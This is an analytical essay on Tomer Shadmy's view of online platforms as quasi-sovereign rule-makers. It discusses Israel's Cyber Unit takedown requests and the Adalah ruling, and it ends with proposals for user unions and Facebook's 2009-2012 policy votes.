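# Tomer Shadmy on Corporations as Quasi-Sovereigns in Digital and AI Governance

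## Shadmy's claim and the case of Facebook

Tomer Shadmy is an Israeli legal scholar who studies the power of large online platforms over their users. A platform such as Facebook writes rules about what users may post, builds software that applies the rules, and removes posts and accounts that break them. States do comparable things with statutes, police and courts. But the limits a constitution places on how the state may treat citizens mostly don't apply to how a company treats its customers. Shadmy describes the platforms as having "quasi-sovereign power", a state-like ability to make and enforce rules that is held by an entity other than a state.

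Shadmy earned her doctorate at Tel Aviv University's law faculty, then held research posts at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, according to an older Federmann Cyber Security Center profile, *Tomer Shadmy*. A newer profile from the Center no longer lists the Institute and gives her present post as research fellow at the Hebrew University's School of Computer Science and Engineering and at the Center. She also teaches computer science, law and ethics as an adjunct, and was earlier a fellow at Harvard Law School's Program on Corporate Governance. Her current research examines how digital rights arise outside human rights law, for instance through technological design or investment practices, according to a profile from the Hebrew University project Three Generations of Digital Human Rights. The latest work that IUCC, Israel's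 inter-university computing centre, lists for her is a March 2024 conference paper on decentralised AI, written with Katrina Ligett.

### A private mandate with public effects

In *Decoding Platform Authority*, Shadmy describes the major platforms as regulators that develop "legislative and enforcement mechanisms" out of data and software, and so turn economic and technological power into political power. In *Private Authority, Public powers*, she writes that Facebook, Google and Amazon get their mandate from property and contract law, while their use of it has public effects.

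Facebook's mandate comes from ordinary property and contract law. As the owner of its servers and code, it may decide who can use them and on what conditions, and users accept those conditions by clicking "agree". A cinema that bans phones relies on the same two bodies of law, but is not considered a sovereign. For Shadmy, Facebook's case is different because its decisions have wider consequences, affecting both the political freedom of individual users and the public sphere as a whole. If Facebook bans a type of political message, the ban alters what voters in a country can tell one another, including voters who never agreed to Facebook's conditions.

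Shadmy's slides for the same paper list the dangers to political freedom under four headings, the first being "Arbitrary Tyrannical Rule". The others concern users' political rights, the design of the public sphere and the instrumental values of democracy. The important word seems to be "arbitrary", which recalls the republican tradition in political philosophy. In that tradition, people are unfree when they live under someone else's unchecked will, even if that person treats them well. On that reading, a platform with generous rules would still be a problem, because its users have no control over whether the rules stay generous.

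Shadmy objects that writing on digital rights tends to address particular rights, such as privacy or free expression, and deals less with the political authority behind all of them. She makes this objection in the abstract of *Power to the Users* (2023), the peer-reviewed article that appears to be the published form of her argument.

The comparison with states is older than Shadmy's work. Chander (2012) opened an article on "Facebookistan" by asking whether the United States, France, Egypt or Mark Zuckerberg ruled it. Facebook then had about 800 million users. Shadmy also shares the phrase "quasi-sovereign power" with the European Union's description of the Three Generations project, CORDIS's *Exploring human rights in the digital age*, which applies it to online platforms. Her own contribution lies more in explaining why lawyers have done so little about a power they can all see.

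### Why the law gets stuck

Lawyers usually sort bodies into public and private before they ask what rights apply. If a city council takes down a poster because of its politics, the person who put it up can invoke constitutional rights against the council, but in most cases they can't do so against Facebook for taking down the same poster. Shadmy thinks this private/public divide has caught American and European lawyers in what she elsewhere calls a "theoretical trap".

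Shadmy's account of the American position is familiar. Constitutional rights in the United States almost never apply between private parties, and the tradition exists to protect the private sphere from government. American lawyers resist treating Facebook as a public body because doing so would let government into a private business.

The European lawyers Shadmy describes also resist classifying Facebook as public, but they are worried about the public sphere. They fear that the classification would mean accepting that shaping the common good is Facebook's proper role. Shadmy shares this worry. She wants to regulate the political power of companies without recognising them as public and so giving them "the legitimacy to shape the public good by themselves".

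Susan Benesch observes in *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020) that international human rights law lets governments restrict speech on five grounds, one of which is national security, and that a company has no national security to protect. Rules written for states contain permissions as well as duties, so a company that took on the status of a public body might claim both.

Shadmy calls each position well justified, but together they leave the companies ruling with few restrictions. Her solution borrows from labour law, which regulates employers' power without treating them as governments, and she ends by proposing organisations of users.

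The trap Shadmy describes looks easier to escape in Europe than her abstract suggests. Many European legal systems recognise "horizontal effects", meaning that courts read fundamental rights into some relationships between private parties. Goanta (2024), in *Radical Reforms*, describes a contribution by Mateusz Grochowski that uses this doctrine to treat free speech on social media as part of a consumer service. A court that took this approach would not have to call Facebook public. In the same collection, Hans Christoph Grigoleit argues that existing contract and consumer law can curb many of the excesses of social media, including unfair terms.

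*A Contractual Approach To Social Media Governance* (2024) also makes this point, in an American context, proposing that courts hold platforms to duties of fairness and diligence through ordinary private litigation. Shadmy treats private law mainly as the source of the platforms' mandate, while these writers think it could also limit them. The American proposal is a call for reform, so it doesn't refute her description of the current situation, but it weakens the claim that the public-private divide itself prevents platforms from being held to such duties.

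### One post, three layers of norms

Shadmy's slides divide a platform's internal governance into three layers of norms: terms of service, user interfaces and algorithmic regulation. They give no examples, so an invented case may help. Suppose a user called Noa photographs a police officer hitting a demonstrator and posts the picture on Facebook with the caption "Remember his face".

When Noa opened her Facebook account, long before she took the picture, she agreed to the terms of service and, through them, to the community standards, Facebook's published rules on what users may post. Facebook wrote these rules by itself and can amend them. They are general and apply to every user. In these respects, the rules resemble legislation, but users had no part in choosing the legislator.

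The user interface governs Noa in a less visible way. It gives her a text box, a photo button and a menu for choosing her audience, but no button for telling Facebook that the picture is evidence of a crime. When a friend of the officer reports the post, he has to pick a complaint from a fixed list, and he picks violence. These features are unusual norms because users can't disobey them, whereas Noa could break the community standards and risk the consequences. Rule-making and enforcement happen in one step. It is hard to find an equivalent in a state, though a bollard in the road comes close.

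Then a classifier, an algorithm trained on earlier decisions, estimates how likely the post is to break the rule on violence. While the score is middling, the ranking system shows the picture to fewer people, and Noa may never find out. When the report arrives, the score goes up and the software deletes the post. This enforcement also involves some legislation, because engineers can change what is banned by moving the threshold for deletion. If they lower it from 90 per cent to 80, they ban a picture that scores 85, and many others like it, without changing the wording of the community standards.

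Noa appeals. A reviewer, or another program, has to decide whether "Remember his face" is a demand for accountability or a threat. Applying a general rule to disputed facts in this way resembles adjudication. In the abstracts, Shadmy mentions legislation and enforcement but not adjudication. The legal scholar Eldar Haber made that comparison in 2016, arguing that search engines play a quasi-judicial role when they decide requests under the "right to be forgotten".

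Shadmy may have omitted adjudication by accident, but it is the function in which Facebook least resembles a state. A judge is supposed to be independent of both the legislature and the police, but here the same company wrote the rule, deleted the post and hears the appeal. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since set up an Oversight Board to review a small share of such decisions.

Outside law has also intervened most in adjudication. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, requires a platform to give Noa reasons for the removal and to run a complaints system, and it lets her take the dispute to an independent settlement body. These duties are part of what the Digital Freedom Fund's *Legal Pathways for Platform Accountability in Europe* describes as the Act's content moderation framework. Zodi (2024) counts complaint mechanisms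 and duties to explain among the typical tools of European platform law, alongside a heavy reliance on self-regulation. Noa would therefore have a better procedure in Berlin than Shadmy's phrase "little restrictions" implies. She would still have had no say in the rule, because the Act requires Facebook to apply its terms with due regard for fundamental rights but lets the company write most of those terms itself.

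### Facebook's rights

So far Facebook appears as a maker of prohibitions. Shadmy (2018), in *The New Social Contract*, makes the more unusual argument that it is also a maker of rights, and that the rights it makes are of a strange sort. The article, which the Boston University International Law Journal accepted for its 2019 volume, analyses Facebook's design, technology and rhetoric. Shadmy concludes that the company's infrastructure promotes "a novel regime of rights" with these features:

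- The rights protect the freedom to feel instead of the freedom to choose.
- They generate no duties.
- They do not limit the platform, which is not accountable to them.
- They work through code, where traditional rights work through discourse and interpretation.

The abstract states these conclusions without the examples from Facebook's design that support them. The claim about duties is therefore the easiest to assess, because it conflicts with something close to a definition. In the standard analysis, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out in 1913, a right in the strict sense always corresponds to a duty that someone else owes the right-holder. If Ann has a right that Ben stay out of her house, then Ben has a duty to Ann to stay out, and these are two descriptions of the same fact. If Ben had no such duty, Ann would have no such right, even if Ben happened to stay out.

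Noa's control over her audience shows what Shadmy seems to have in mind. Facebook gives her a menu that lets her keep a picture from her employer. This control looks like a right to privacy and serves a similar purpose. But if Facebook redesigns or removes the menu, Noa cannot say that Facebook has wronged her, unless some outside law intervenes, because Facebook never took on a duty to keep it. In Hohfeld's terms, she had a privilege, meaning that she was free to use the menu while it was there, but no right that Facebook keep it.

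Facebook encouraged the confusion by describing its principles in the language of rights. In 2009 it published a draft of these principles, which VentureBeat reprinted, as the foundation of users' "rights and responsibilities". The first is a "Freedom to Share", and the draft says that only law, technology and "evolving social norms" should limit the pursuit of the principles. Edoardo Celeste later compared Facebook's terms with several bills of rights for social media users. According to HIIG's *A constitution for social media*, he thinks the terms seem to adopt a constitutional tone deliberately, but the instruments he studied do not yet serve a real constitutional function. His view is consistent with Shadmy's charge that the rights bind nobody.

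The draft principles fit her first point less well, since a freedom to share and a promise of "greater power to share and connect" describe choice and action far more than feelings. Shadmy may be thinking of design more than slogans. A privacy menu can make Noa feel in control of her information while the company goes on collecting it, which would give her a freedom to feel in place of a freedom to choose. This reading is plausible, though the abstract does not spell it out. Even if it is right, the point about feeling matters less than the point about duties. Legal philosophers have long disagreed over whether rights protect choices or interests, and feeling safe is an interest. A right to feel safe would be legitimate if somebody had a duty to respect it.

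The contrast between code and interpretation also needs qualifying. Lawyers can dispute what counts as speech under a constitutional right, a court gives reasons for its answer, and a later court may decide differently. Noa's audience menu is either set to "friends" or not, and she has nobody to argue with about it. The contrast seems right for two of Shadmy's three layers, interfaces and classifiers. It holds only partly for the terms of service, because human reviewers have to interpret the community standards, and the Oversight Board, which began its work after Shadmy wrote, publishes reasoned decisions about what they mean.

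"No duties" describes the regime that Facebook built, but it may never have been accurate as law. A court might still find duties in the contract, such as the proposed duties of fairness and diligence. In the European Union, Noa's right to reasons for a removal is now a right in Hohfeld's full sense, because Facebook has a corresponding duty to give them. But a legislature created that duty. Shadmy claimed that Facebook's own rights do not create any duties, and the European reforms, if anything, support her claim.

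She ends the abstract by saying that most users "seem unaware" that any of this is a system of norms. The hedge is appropriate because an analysis of design and rhetoric can show what Facebook presents to its users, but finding out how they understand it would require asking them.

### Kohl's immunity argument and the word "sovereign"

A sovereign, in the traditional legal sense, answers to nobody. "Sovereign" may therefore be the wrong word for Facebook, which is subject to many courts and needs a state to enforce its contracts and keep trespassers off its servers.

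Kohl (2024), in *Towards a Regulatory Theory of Platform Rule*, gives the most useful test of Shadmy's claim, because she also speaks of platform "sovereignty" and traces it to something states gave away. She starts with section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which frees online intermediaries from liability for wrongs that other people commit on their services. If a neighbour libels Noa on Facebook, she can sue the neighbour but generally not Facebook.

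Kohl distinguishes granting immunity sharply from delegation. A state that delegates gives a company a duty to regulate, while a state that grants immunity leaves it free to regulate well, badly or not at all without having to account for it. In Kohl's view, an immune company is by definition self-governing, as far as the immunity extends. Within that area platforms are the final authority, or, as she puts it, "sovereign" with a small "s".

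She then argues that section 230 is less odd than it looks. Judges have immunity so that they can rule. Corporations have always had something similar, since a corporation is a legal device that lets a group govern itself while shielded from outside accountability. Thomas Hobbes disliked this in the seventeenth century, calling corporate charters "exemptions from law" and comparing corporations inside a commonwealth to "worms in the entrails of a natural man". Kohl sees platforms as the latest case of an old arrangement in which states and corporations share sovereignty.

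Kohl accepts the objection that, in the formal constitutional hierarchy, the state was sovereign all along because it can revoke any immunity it grants. But she says that applying this in practice assumes governments would be able, legally and practically, to take over the supervision of cyberspace, and she doubts they would.

Shadmy's "quasi" answers the formal part of the objection, that Facebook is not supreme because Congress could change the law. She claims only that Facebook resembles a sovereign. But the word doesn't explain why states allow platforms to act somewhat like states. Shadmy explains that through the other half of her claim, that platforms draw a mandate from property and contract, and here Kohl supplies something that seems to be missing. Contract explains why Noa is bound by Facebook's rules, but it takes Facebook's legal immunity to explain why someone who never joined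 Facebook, but was libeled there by a user, generally can't sue the company.

Section 230's immunity can't fully explain Facebook's power to make and enforce rules for its users, and this counts in Shadmy's favour. Section 230 is American law. The European Union gives platforms a narrower protection, which a platform can lose if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up, yet Facebook writes and enforces rules for its European users much as it does for Americans. If Congress repealed section 230, Facebook would still own its servers and have its users' agreement to its terms. It might well delete more than before, for fear of being sued over what it left up.

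Kohl and Shadmy disagree mainly about what to do with the public-private divide. Kohl wants to treat platforms as hybrid private-public actors and then ask how the constitutional restraints on government could be adapted to them. For Shadmy, that comes close to granting the public status she wants to withhold. Kohl could reply that platforms already govern, and that denying them public status has not made them govern any less. Shadmy worries about what else a company might claim once it had that status. Her concern would be easier to assess if her abstracts gave a case in which public status had increased a company's power.

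## Israel's takedown requests to platforms

In Noa's case, a friend of the police officer reported her picture to Facebook. An Israeli prosecutor could have reported it instead, as a threat against a public servant. Facebook would still have judged the picture under its community standards. If Facebook had removed it, Noa would have received the same notice, with no mention of the prosecutor.

Israel's State Attorney's Office set up a Cyber Unit in 2015, which now sends platforms tens of thousands of takedown requests a year. Israel's High Court of Justice rejected a petition against the practice on 12 April 2021 in *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel*, usually called *Adalah v. Cyber Unit*. Eleven days later, Shadmy and Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, criticised most of the court's reasoning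 in *Protection Gaps in Public Law Governing Cyberspace* (2021). The case is a useful test of Shadmy's wider argument because a state and a platform exercise power over the same user at the same time.

### The voluntary track

Israeli prosecutors have two ways to get a post removed. One is to ask a judge for an order under a 2017 statute, but the statute covers only listed offences, such as illegal gambling, drug dealing and the online activity of terrorist organisations, and the list omits incitement to violence and sexual harassment. A "Facebook bill" would have let courts order the removal of that content too, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had it blocked in 2018.

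To fill the gap, the Cyber Unit uses what it calls the voluntary track. The judgment describes the steps:

1. A government body, usually a security agency, sends the unit a post.
2. An examiner checks whether the post looks like a criminal offence, and one of the unit's lawyers checks again. Posts about elected officials need the State Attorney's approval.
3. The unit goes ahead only if the post appears to break both Israeli law and the platform's own terms, if its severity or reach justifies a report, and if the interests in removing it outweigh free expression.
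4. The unit reports the post to the platform. Its internal procedure forbids it to phrase the report as a demand. Several platforms treat the unit as a "reliable reporter" and look at its reports sooner than others.
5. The platform decides under its own rules. If it removes the post, it tells the user which rule the post broke, but typically not that the state asked.

Shadmy and Shany say that platforms accept about 90 per cent of Israel's takedown requests. In 2018, 99 per cent of the requests concerned terrorism offences and incitement to violence. Facebook received 87 per cent of that year's requests and Twitter 8 per cent.

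The volume of requests has since grown a lot. The table's figures up to 2019 come from the judgment, and the later ones are from *ההתמודדות הלאומית עם השפעה זרה במרחב הדיגיטלי* (2026), an audit by Israel's State Comptroller of how the state handles foreign influence online.

| Year | Requests sent to platforms | Share that led to removal |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,241 | 76.5% |
| 2017 | 12,351 | 88% |
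| 2018 | 14,283 | 92% |
| 2019 | 19,606 | 90% |
| 2021 | 7,300 | 82% |
| 2022 | 28,000 | 85% |
| 2023 | 54,300 | 86% |
| 2024 (January to September) | 73,300 | 75% |

The two sets of figures may count different things, since a single report can list tens or hundreds of links. The unit filters the requests it receives from other government bodies. In the 2024 period it received 106,700 and passed on about two thirds of them.

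Meta seems to comply more often than platforms in general. According to The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026), Drop Site News put Meta's compliance rate since October 2023 at 94 per cent. In the audit, the Comptroller singled out Telegram as hard to work with, which may explain some of the difference.

### What the court decided

The petitioners were Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel. They argued that the unit was deciding what counts as illegal speech without a court, a hearing or a statute. The government replied that it was exercising no authority, because platforms were free to ignore its requests.

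Justice Hanan Melcer, who wrote the leading opinion, rejected the government's reply. He discussed a case from the state's first years, in which an education official had "requested" that private schools not employ a teacher whose political activity the prime minister opposed. The court then treated the request as an order because schools would tend to give in. Melcer thought a multinational company was better placed to refuse than a school. But the unit deals with the platforms repeatedly, and the government could regulate them if they refused too often. Melcer considered that possibility enough to make the requests government acts, which need some basis in law.

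Shadmy and Shany attribute the power to regulate to the unit itself, while Melcer attributed it to "the government, or someone on its behalf". In his version the pressure is subtler, because the unit never has to threaten regulation itself.

Melcer found the legal basis in Article 32 of Basic Law: The Government, which lets the government do anything lawful that no statute assigns to another authority. This residual power can't justify infringing a basic right, so the outcome depended on whether the requests infringed one. Melcer, joined by Justice Alex Stein, held that the petitioners hadn't proved an infringement. Chief Justice Esther Hayut agreed that the requests were government acts but would have dismissed the petition without ruling on rights.

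The Library of Congress, in *Israel* (2021), reported that the ruling "legitimizes" the procedure. But Melcer wrote that the state was "at times just barely" within the law. He urged the unit to publish its procedure and keep proper records, and the state to consider legislation. Shadmy and Shany suspect that the court made a special effort to preserve a useful stopgap.

### The court's reasons

The petitioners could not name a lawful post that had disappeared because of a request. Shadmy and Shany answer that the system itself hides the evidence, because users don't know that the state was involved and the unit kept no full record of what it had asked platforms to remove. Hayut partly agreed. She blamed the unit rather than the petitioners for the missing facts, but faulted the petitioners for not focusing their case on disclosure.

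Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar who once ran the legal side of Google's web search, looks for indirect evidence in *When Platforms Do the State’s Bidding, Who Is Accountable?* Keller (2022) assumes ten items per report and estimates that platforms refused to remove about 20,000 items in 2019. She infers that the platforms thought these items were lawful, since leaving illegal content up is risky for them. The inference is reasonable, but the refused items presumably stayed online. They suggest that prosecutors make mistakes, which makes it likely that platforms acted on other mistaken requests.

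The court also set a high standard of proof. Melcer described two definitions of an infringement. The broad definition, from the former chief justice Aharon Barak, requires only a real possibility of harm. The narrow one, from the scholar Barak Medina, requires that the state act intentionally and that the consequences be certain. Melcer said he didn't need to choose, but then asked for proof that the unit's work "directly and certainly" violates rights, which is close to the narrow definition. Under the broad one, the state might have had to justify its actions.

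Melcer thought that much of the removed content might come from bots and avatars (automated accounts and fake personas), which have no human rights. Shadmy and Shany reply that the law on this is unsettled, and that software was mostly spreading what people had written anyway. They also argue that a person who speaks through a fake persona is speaking anonymously, and that anonymous speech deserves protection. Their claim about software is weaker now, because the Comptroller's audit describes AI tools that let a hostile actor cheaply produce convincing text and video, along with the personas to spread them. Keller's objection is less affected by this change. She points out that removing a post also stops people in Israel from reading it, and those readers have rights even if a machine wrote the post.

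On territory, Melcer doubted that Israel's Basic Law protects, say, someone abroad who calls for violence against an Israeli embassy. Shadmy and Shany present this as one of the grounds for rejecting the petition, though Melcer treated it more as an open question that neither side had argued. They give three answers:

- On some readings of international human rights law, a state is responsible for removing the posts of people outside its territory.
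- Some of the affected users probably live in the occupied territories, where, on mainstream readings, Israel has human rights obligations.
- If the users are foreigners acting abroad, it's unclear why Israeli prosecutors have any authority over their posts.

Drop Site News later reported, based on leaked Meta data, that the requests overwhelmingly targeted users from Arab and Muslim-majority countries. Melcer may therefore have guessed correctly where the users were, but this makes the question of the prosecutors' authority harder to avoid.

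The petitioners had sued only the state, and their lawyer told the court that they had no dispute with Facebook. Hayut considered this a fatal flaw, because only the platforms could say how much weight they give to a prosecutor's request. Shadmy and Shany find this hard to reconcile with the rest of the ruling. If the state's power to regulate platforms makes its requests government acts, they don't see how the platforms' account of their deliberations would remove the threat to rights. They add that Israel has no equivalent of section 230, so a platform that ignores a prosecutor's request risks liability and may be unable to refuse.

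Platforms still refused about a quarter of Israel's requests in 2024. A source told The Intercept that Meta also declined an Israeli proposal for a general ban on images of war damage inside Israel. Keller explains the pressure more convincingly, arguing that a company with no stake in a post loses little by deleting it and so may comply without feeling coerced. Platforms also adopted many of their rules under government pressure. Keller thinks the court should have considered what happened to users' speech rather than how a corporation felt.

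Shadmy and Shany also write that the court counted an appeal to Facebook's Oversight Board as a remedy. The English text of the judgment is less clear, because Melcer described the Board early on but didn't name it when he wrote much later that users have "other remedies, including against the online platform operators". Whether or not the court meant the Board, Shadmy and Shany argue that it can't be an effective remedy for the millions of users whose posts platforms remove, since it picks a few borderline cases out of many thousands. By Keller's count, it resolved 21 cases in 2021. The Board also interprets Facebook's rules, so even a user who wins there doesn't get the rights she would have against a state.

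Suing the platform is not much more effective. Keller found that none of the dozens of American lawsuits to restore content had succeeded. German courts have required Facebook to offer fair procedures, but still let it remove lawful posts.

### Who removed the post?

Melcer concluded that when a platform removes a post at its own discretion, "it cannot be said that it is the state that infringes the right". He added that the users concerned are deemed to have agreed to the platform's rules. Shadmy and Shany don't discuss that remark, but it bears on Shadmy's claim that Facebook's mandate over users comes partly from its contract with them. In *Adalah*, the contract also helped the state, because users' agreement to it became a reason to doubt that the state had infringed their rights.

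When The Intercept asked about requests during the 2026 war with Iran, a Meta spokesman said that anyone can report content and that Meta applies its own policies regardless of who does. This treats the prosecutor as just another user reporting content. The state can then say that Facebook made the decision, while Facebook can say that Noa broke a rule, so neither has to answer for the state's choice to target her picture. Shadmy and Shany object that a state must protect rights as well as refrain from violating them, and that asking a company to infringe them can't be compatible with that duty.

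Keller adds that the interests of platforms and governments can converge, because a platform with more freedom to restrict its users is more useful to a government that wants speech restricted. Platform rules also often ban more than the law does. In some of the requests The Intercept saw, the prosecutors cited only Meta's rules, which prohibit many kinds of praise for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and did not claim that the post broke Israeli law. Yet the unit's procedure, as the Comptroller described it in 2026, requires an offence under Israeli law. The prosecutors may have checked for one internally without mentioning it in the request, but if they didn't, they were enforcing Meta's rules instead of Israel's.

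### After the ruling

Israel has passed no statute on the voluntary track since the ruling. Gideon Sa'ar later revived the Facebook bill as justice minister, according to the Morning Star, but the Comptroller found in July 2026 that the regulation of platforms had not advanced. Members of parliament introduced new bills in 2026. One, *הצעת חוק אחריות במרחב הרשת, התשפ"ו–2026*, would regulate platforms and make Israeli law enforceable online. Another, *הצעת חוק למניעת הפצת תוכן פוגעני ברשת החברתית, התשפ״ו–2026*, has about thirty sponsors and would require social networks to act against harmful content. Neither seems to have passed.

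Keller takes seriously the practical problem that the volume of requests would pose for any statute. The unit sent platforms about 270 requests a day in the first nine months of 2024, and judges probably could not review that many quickly enough to stop dangerous posts.

A lower court has meanwhile limited what can count as "voluntary". The Israeli police asked Tether, a cryptocurrency company, to freeze an account abroad, and then obtained a court order to keep it frozen. In March 2026 the Central District Court cancelled the order for lack of authority, in a ruling that appears in English as Afik & Co.'s *Other Appeal (Center) 54295-12-25 Artyom Nadorenko v. State of Israel* (2026). The judge distinguished *Adalah* because the freeze harmed a person's property and the friendly request was only a "trigger" for a coercive act, so the ruling does not restrict takedown requests. But he was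 less demanding about evidence than Melcer had been. He did not treat the appellant's failure to prove that he owned the account as decisive, since requiring such proof could leave an unauthorised act standing. Shadmy and Shany had criticised *Adalah* on much the same ground.

They also noted that the court had not ruled out future petitions. A new petitioner would have more evidence to present. Melcer accepted that the unit would need express authority if it were acting against protected political speech, and the documents that The Intercept saw include requests to remove posts expressing outrage at a far-right minister's storming of the Al-Aqsa Mosque. The Intercept's report doesn't establish whether Meta removed those posts.

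### Delegated jurisdiction

A platform can also be described as a delegate of the state. Jankov (2026), in *When Platforms Judge*, defines jurisdiction as the authority to apply general norms to particular cases with binding effect. When a statute requires a platform to identify and remove hate speech, the platform interprets a public norm, finds the facts and imposes a consequence before any court is involved. Jankov calls this delegated jurisdiction. Her main examples are the EU's Digital Services Act and Canada's proposed Online Harms Act.

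Shadmy specifies that the delegation is statutory, so her theory does not cover Israel's takedown requests. No Israeli law requires Facebook to judge the posts that the Cyber Unit reports, and according to the Comptroller's audit, removal depends on the platforms' "goodwill". Melcer called the arrangement "inverse regulation" because the company decides what to do about the posts that the state reports.

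Where Jankov's description fits, it weakens the view that platforms are rulers in their own right, because a legislature can narrow or take back the authority it delegates. A platform that applies a statutory definition of hate speech is closer to a government agency than to a sovereign, though courts supervise it less. But delegation covers only part of what platforms do. As Shadmy says, Facebook relies on contract and property when it removes a lawful post under its own standards. Legislatures also chose platforms partly because they already had rules, reviewers and software that could delete a post in seconds, so delegation added to the platforms' existing power.

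Israel's takedown requests give Shadmy's account firmer support. For most of these posts, no statute allowed prosecutors to obtain a removal order, so they asked a company, which could remove the posts without one.

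## Shadmy's proposal for user organisations

Noa had no say in the rule that Facebook applied to her picture. If a prosecutor had reported the picture, she wouldn't have known. Shadmy thinks users in her position need a lasting organisation that can speak for them inside the company. She models it on the trade union and sometimes calls it a "users union".

### The labour law model

Shadmy proposes two ways to address the political power of platforms. The first is ordinary regulation in areas such as data protection, antitrust and privacy. The second is laws that help users act together. Some would require platforms to give users tools to organise, and others would change how the companies are governed so that user organisations have a voice in decisions.

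Labour law has the same two parts. A minimum wage protects every worker, whether or not they are in a union, and collective bargaining lets workers seek more than the minimum. In the United States, an employer must negotiate with a union that most of its workers have chosen, and must do so before changing their working conditions. Garden (2024), in *Platform Unions*, gives the example of a company that wants to alter its health insurance plan. If its workers have a union, the company must bargain before making the change instead of announcing it once it is final, and the two sides may find another solution to the problem that prompted it.

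A factory owner who bargains with a union still runs a private business and does not come to speak for the public. Shadmy likewise wants platforms to remain private when they bargain with user organisations, because she fears that public status would legitimise their rule.

It's less clear how much power the organisations would have. Shadmy gives them a "voice" in one abstract and has them "oversee" decision-making in *Decoding Platform Authority*. Neither word implies a veto. Garden, who works out a similar idea in far more detail, lists several workplace models that users could copy. Under codetermination, for instance, workers elect some of the company's directors, while a union negotiates a contract from outside. Shadmy's interest in corporate governance points to the first model and her term "users unions" to the second. The choice would matter at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls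 a majority of shareholder votes. Directors elected by users would learn a lot about the company's plans, but the directors he had chosen could outvote them.

Shadmy closes her slides with a line from a 1933 dissent by the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, which ties liberty to "participation by the many in the responsibilities and determinations of business". She adds no comment, but the line supports a claim missing from her labour law analogy, that people who only ever obey a company's decisions may lose the habit of governing themselves, even if the decisions are good.

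The case concerned a Florida tax on chain stores, and Brandeis wanted to let the state use taxes to hold back large corporations. He was defending small shopkeepers, who took part in business as owners. Applied to Facebook, his argument supports breaking up the company at least as well as it supports giving its users a union. Shadmy can accept both, since antitrust belongs to her first channel.

### A dispute over one rule

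Suppose Facebook plans to widen its community standards on violence to cover any picture of an identifiable official whose caption might encourage hostility. Noa's picture would clearly break the new rule. A user organisation might contest the change like this:

1. Users organise. Shadmy would have the law make Facebook provide the tools. The rest of this step is invented: Noa joins through a button in her account settings, as do two million others.
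2. Facebook tells the organisation about the change in advance and hands over relevant information, such as how many lawful posts the new rule removed in trials. Garden proposes the duties to notify and inform, with safeguards for trade secrets. The trials are invented.
3. The members vote to exempt pictures of officials on duty. This step is invented, though a group of YouTube creators did use online polls to settle its demands.
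4. The organisation argues for the exemption within Facebook's decision-making process. This is Shadmy's step, but she doesn't specify whether it happens in a boardroom, a committee or a negotiation.
5. Facebook refuses. Shadmy's abstracts have no rule for deadlock. American labour law lets an employer impose its own terms at this point, which Garden thinks rewards employers for holding out. She suggests keeping the old rule in force until the union agrees, or letting an arbitrator decide.

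Most of the organisation's power depends on the fifth step, because the other four are only consultation if Facebook can go ahead anyway. Even if the organisation won on the wording, Noa's picture might still be removed under the old rule, because engineers could lower the classifier's threshold for deletion. The organisation would therefore need a say in all three of Shadmy's layers of norms.

### What users can withhold

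Garden warns that a legal right to bargain, without other sources of power, produces only ceremonial collective action. Workers can stop production, but a user who stops posting loses touch with friends and does Facebook little harm, so everyone has reason to wait for others to leave first. Solidarity is also harder to build at this scale. The American Postal Workers Union represents about 200,000 people, whereas Facebook had 196 million daily users in the United States and Canada in early 2022.

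The volunteers who run Reddit's forums are probably the users best placed to strike, since the site depends on their work. In 2023 they closed thousands of forums to protest new charges for outside developers. Reddit's chief executive said the company wasn't negotiating, and Reddit later took over one of the largest protesting forums.

Publicity has worked better. Mothers campaigned and got Facebook to change how it treated breastfeeding photos. The YouTube creators, who allied with the German union IG Metall in 2019, combined a media campaign with lawsuits and complaints to regulators. YouTube refused to deal with them as a group, but Garden thinks they influenced its policies. A permanent organisation could use these methods more steadily than a one-off campaign, which counts in favour of Shadmy's proposal. It would still need money, and most users have no wages from which it could collect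 dues, as unions usually do. Garden's most promising option is to make platforms pay a fixed amount per user, though she accepts that this could make the organisation's loyalties look divided.

Conflicts of interest among users seem to me the harder problem.

Workers disagree about many things, but almost all of them want higher pay from their employer, whereas rules on content mostly settle disputes between users. Noa wants her picture to stay up, while the officer, who may well have an account too, wants it removed. Garden suggests that people who earn money from their posts and people who only read them could approve an agreement separately, and that advertisers should be kept apart from both. That doesn't help here, because Noa and the officer are the same kind of user. They might agree more easily on procedure, such as requiring Facebook to tell a user when a prosecutor has reported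 a post.

A user organisation could also give Facebook some of the legitimacy that Shadmy wants to deny it. In *Adalah*, Justice Melcer treated users as having agreed to a platform's rules. That view would be far more persuasive if the users' elected representatives had approved the rules. Shadmy could reply that legitimacy is harmless when it comes from users, but that depends on how many of them take part.

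### Facebook's votes

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let users comment and vote on its policies. It did so in response to protests over its claim to the right to use people's information indefinitely after they left. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos report in *A Democracy called Facebook?* that a proposal normally went to a vote if it drew 7,000 comments, and that the result was binding if 30 per cent of active users voted. Three of the twelve proposals reached a vote.

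The turnout figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) and, for the last vote, the totals that Engelmann and colleagues report.

| Vote | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 0.32% | 74% for the new policies | Waived the threshold and adopted them |
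| June 2012 | 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 0.06% | 88% against | Adopted them and ended voting |

Facebook applied the threshold only when users disagreed with it. In 2009 it said it would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but in 2012 the threshold was still 30 per cent, which was then about 300 million votes.

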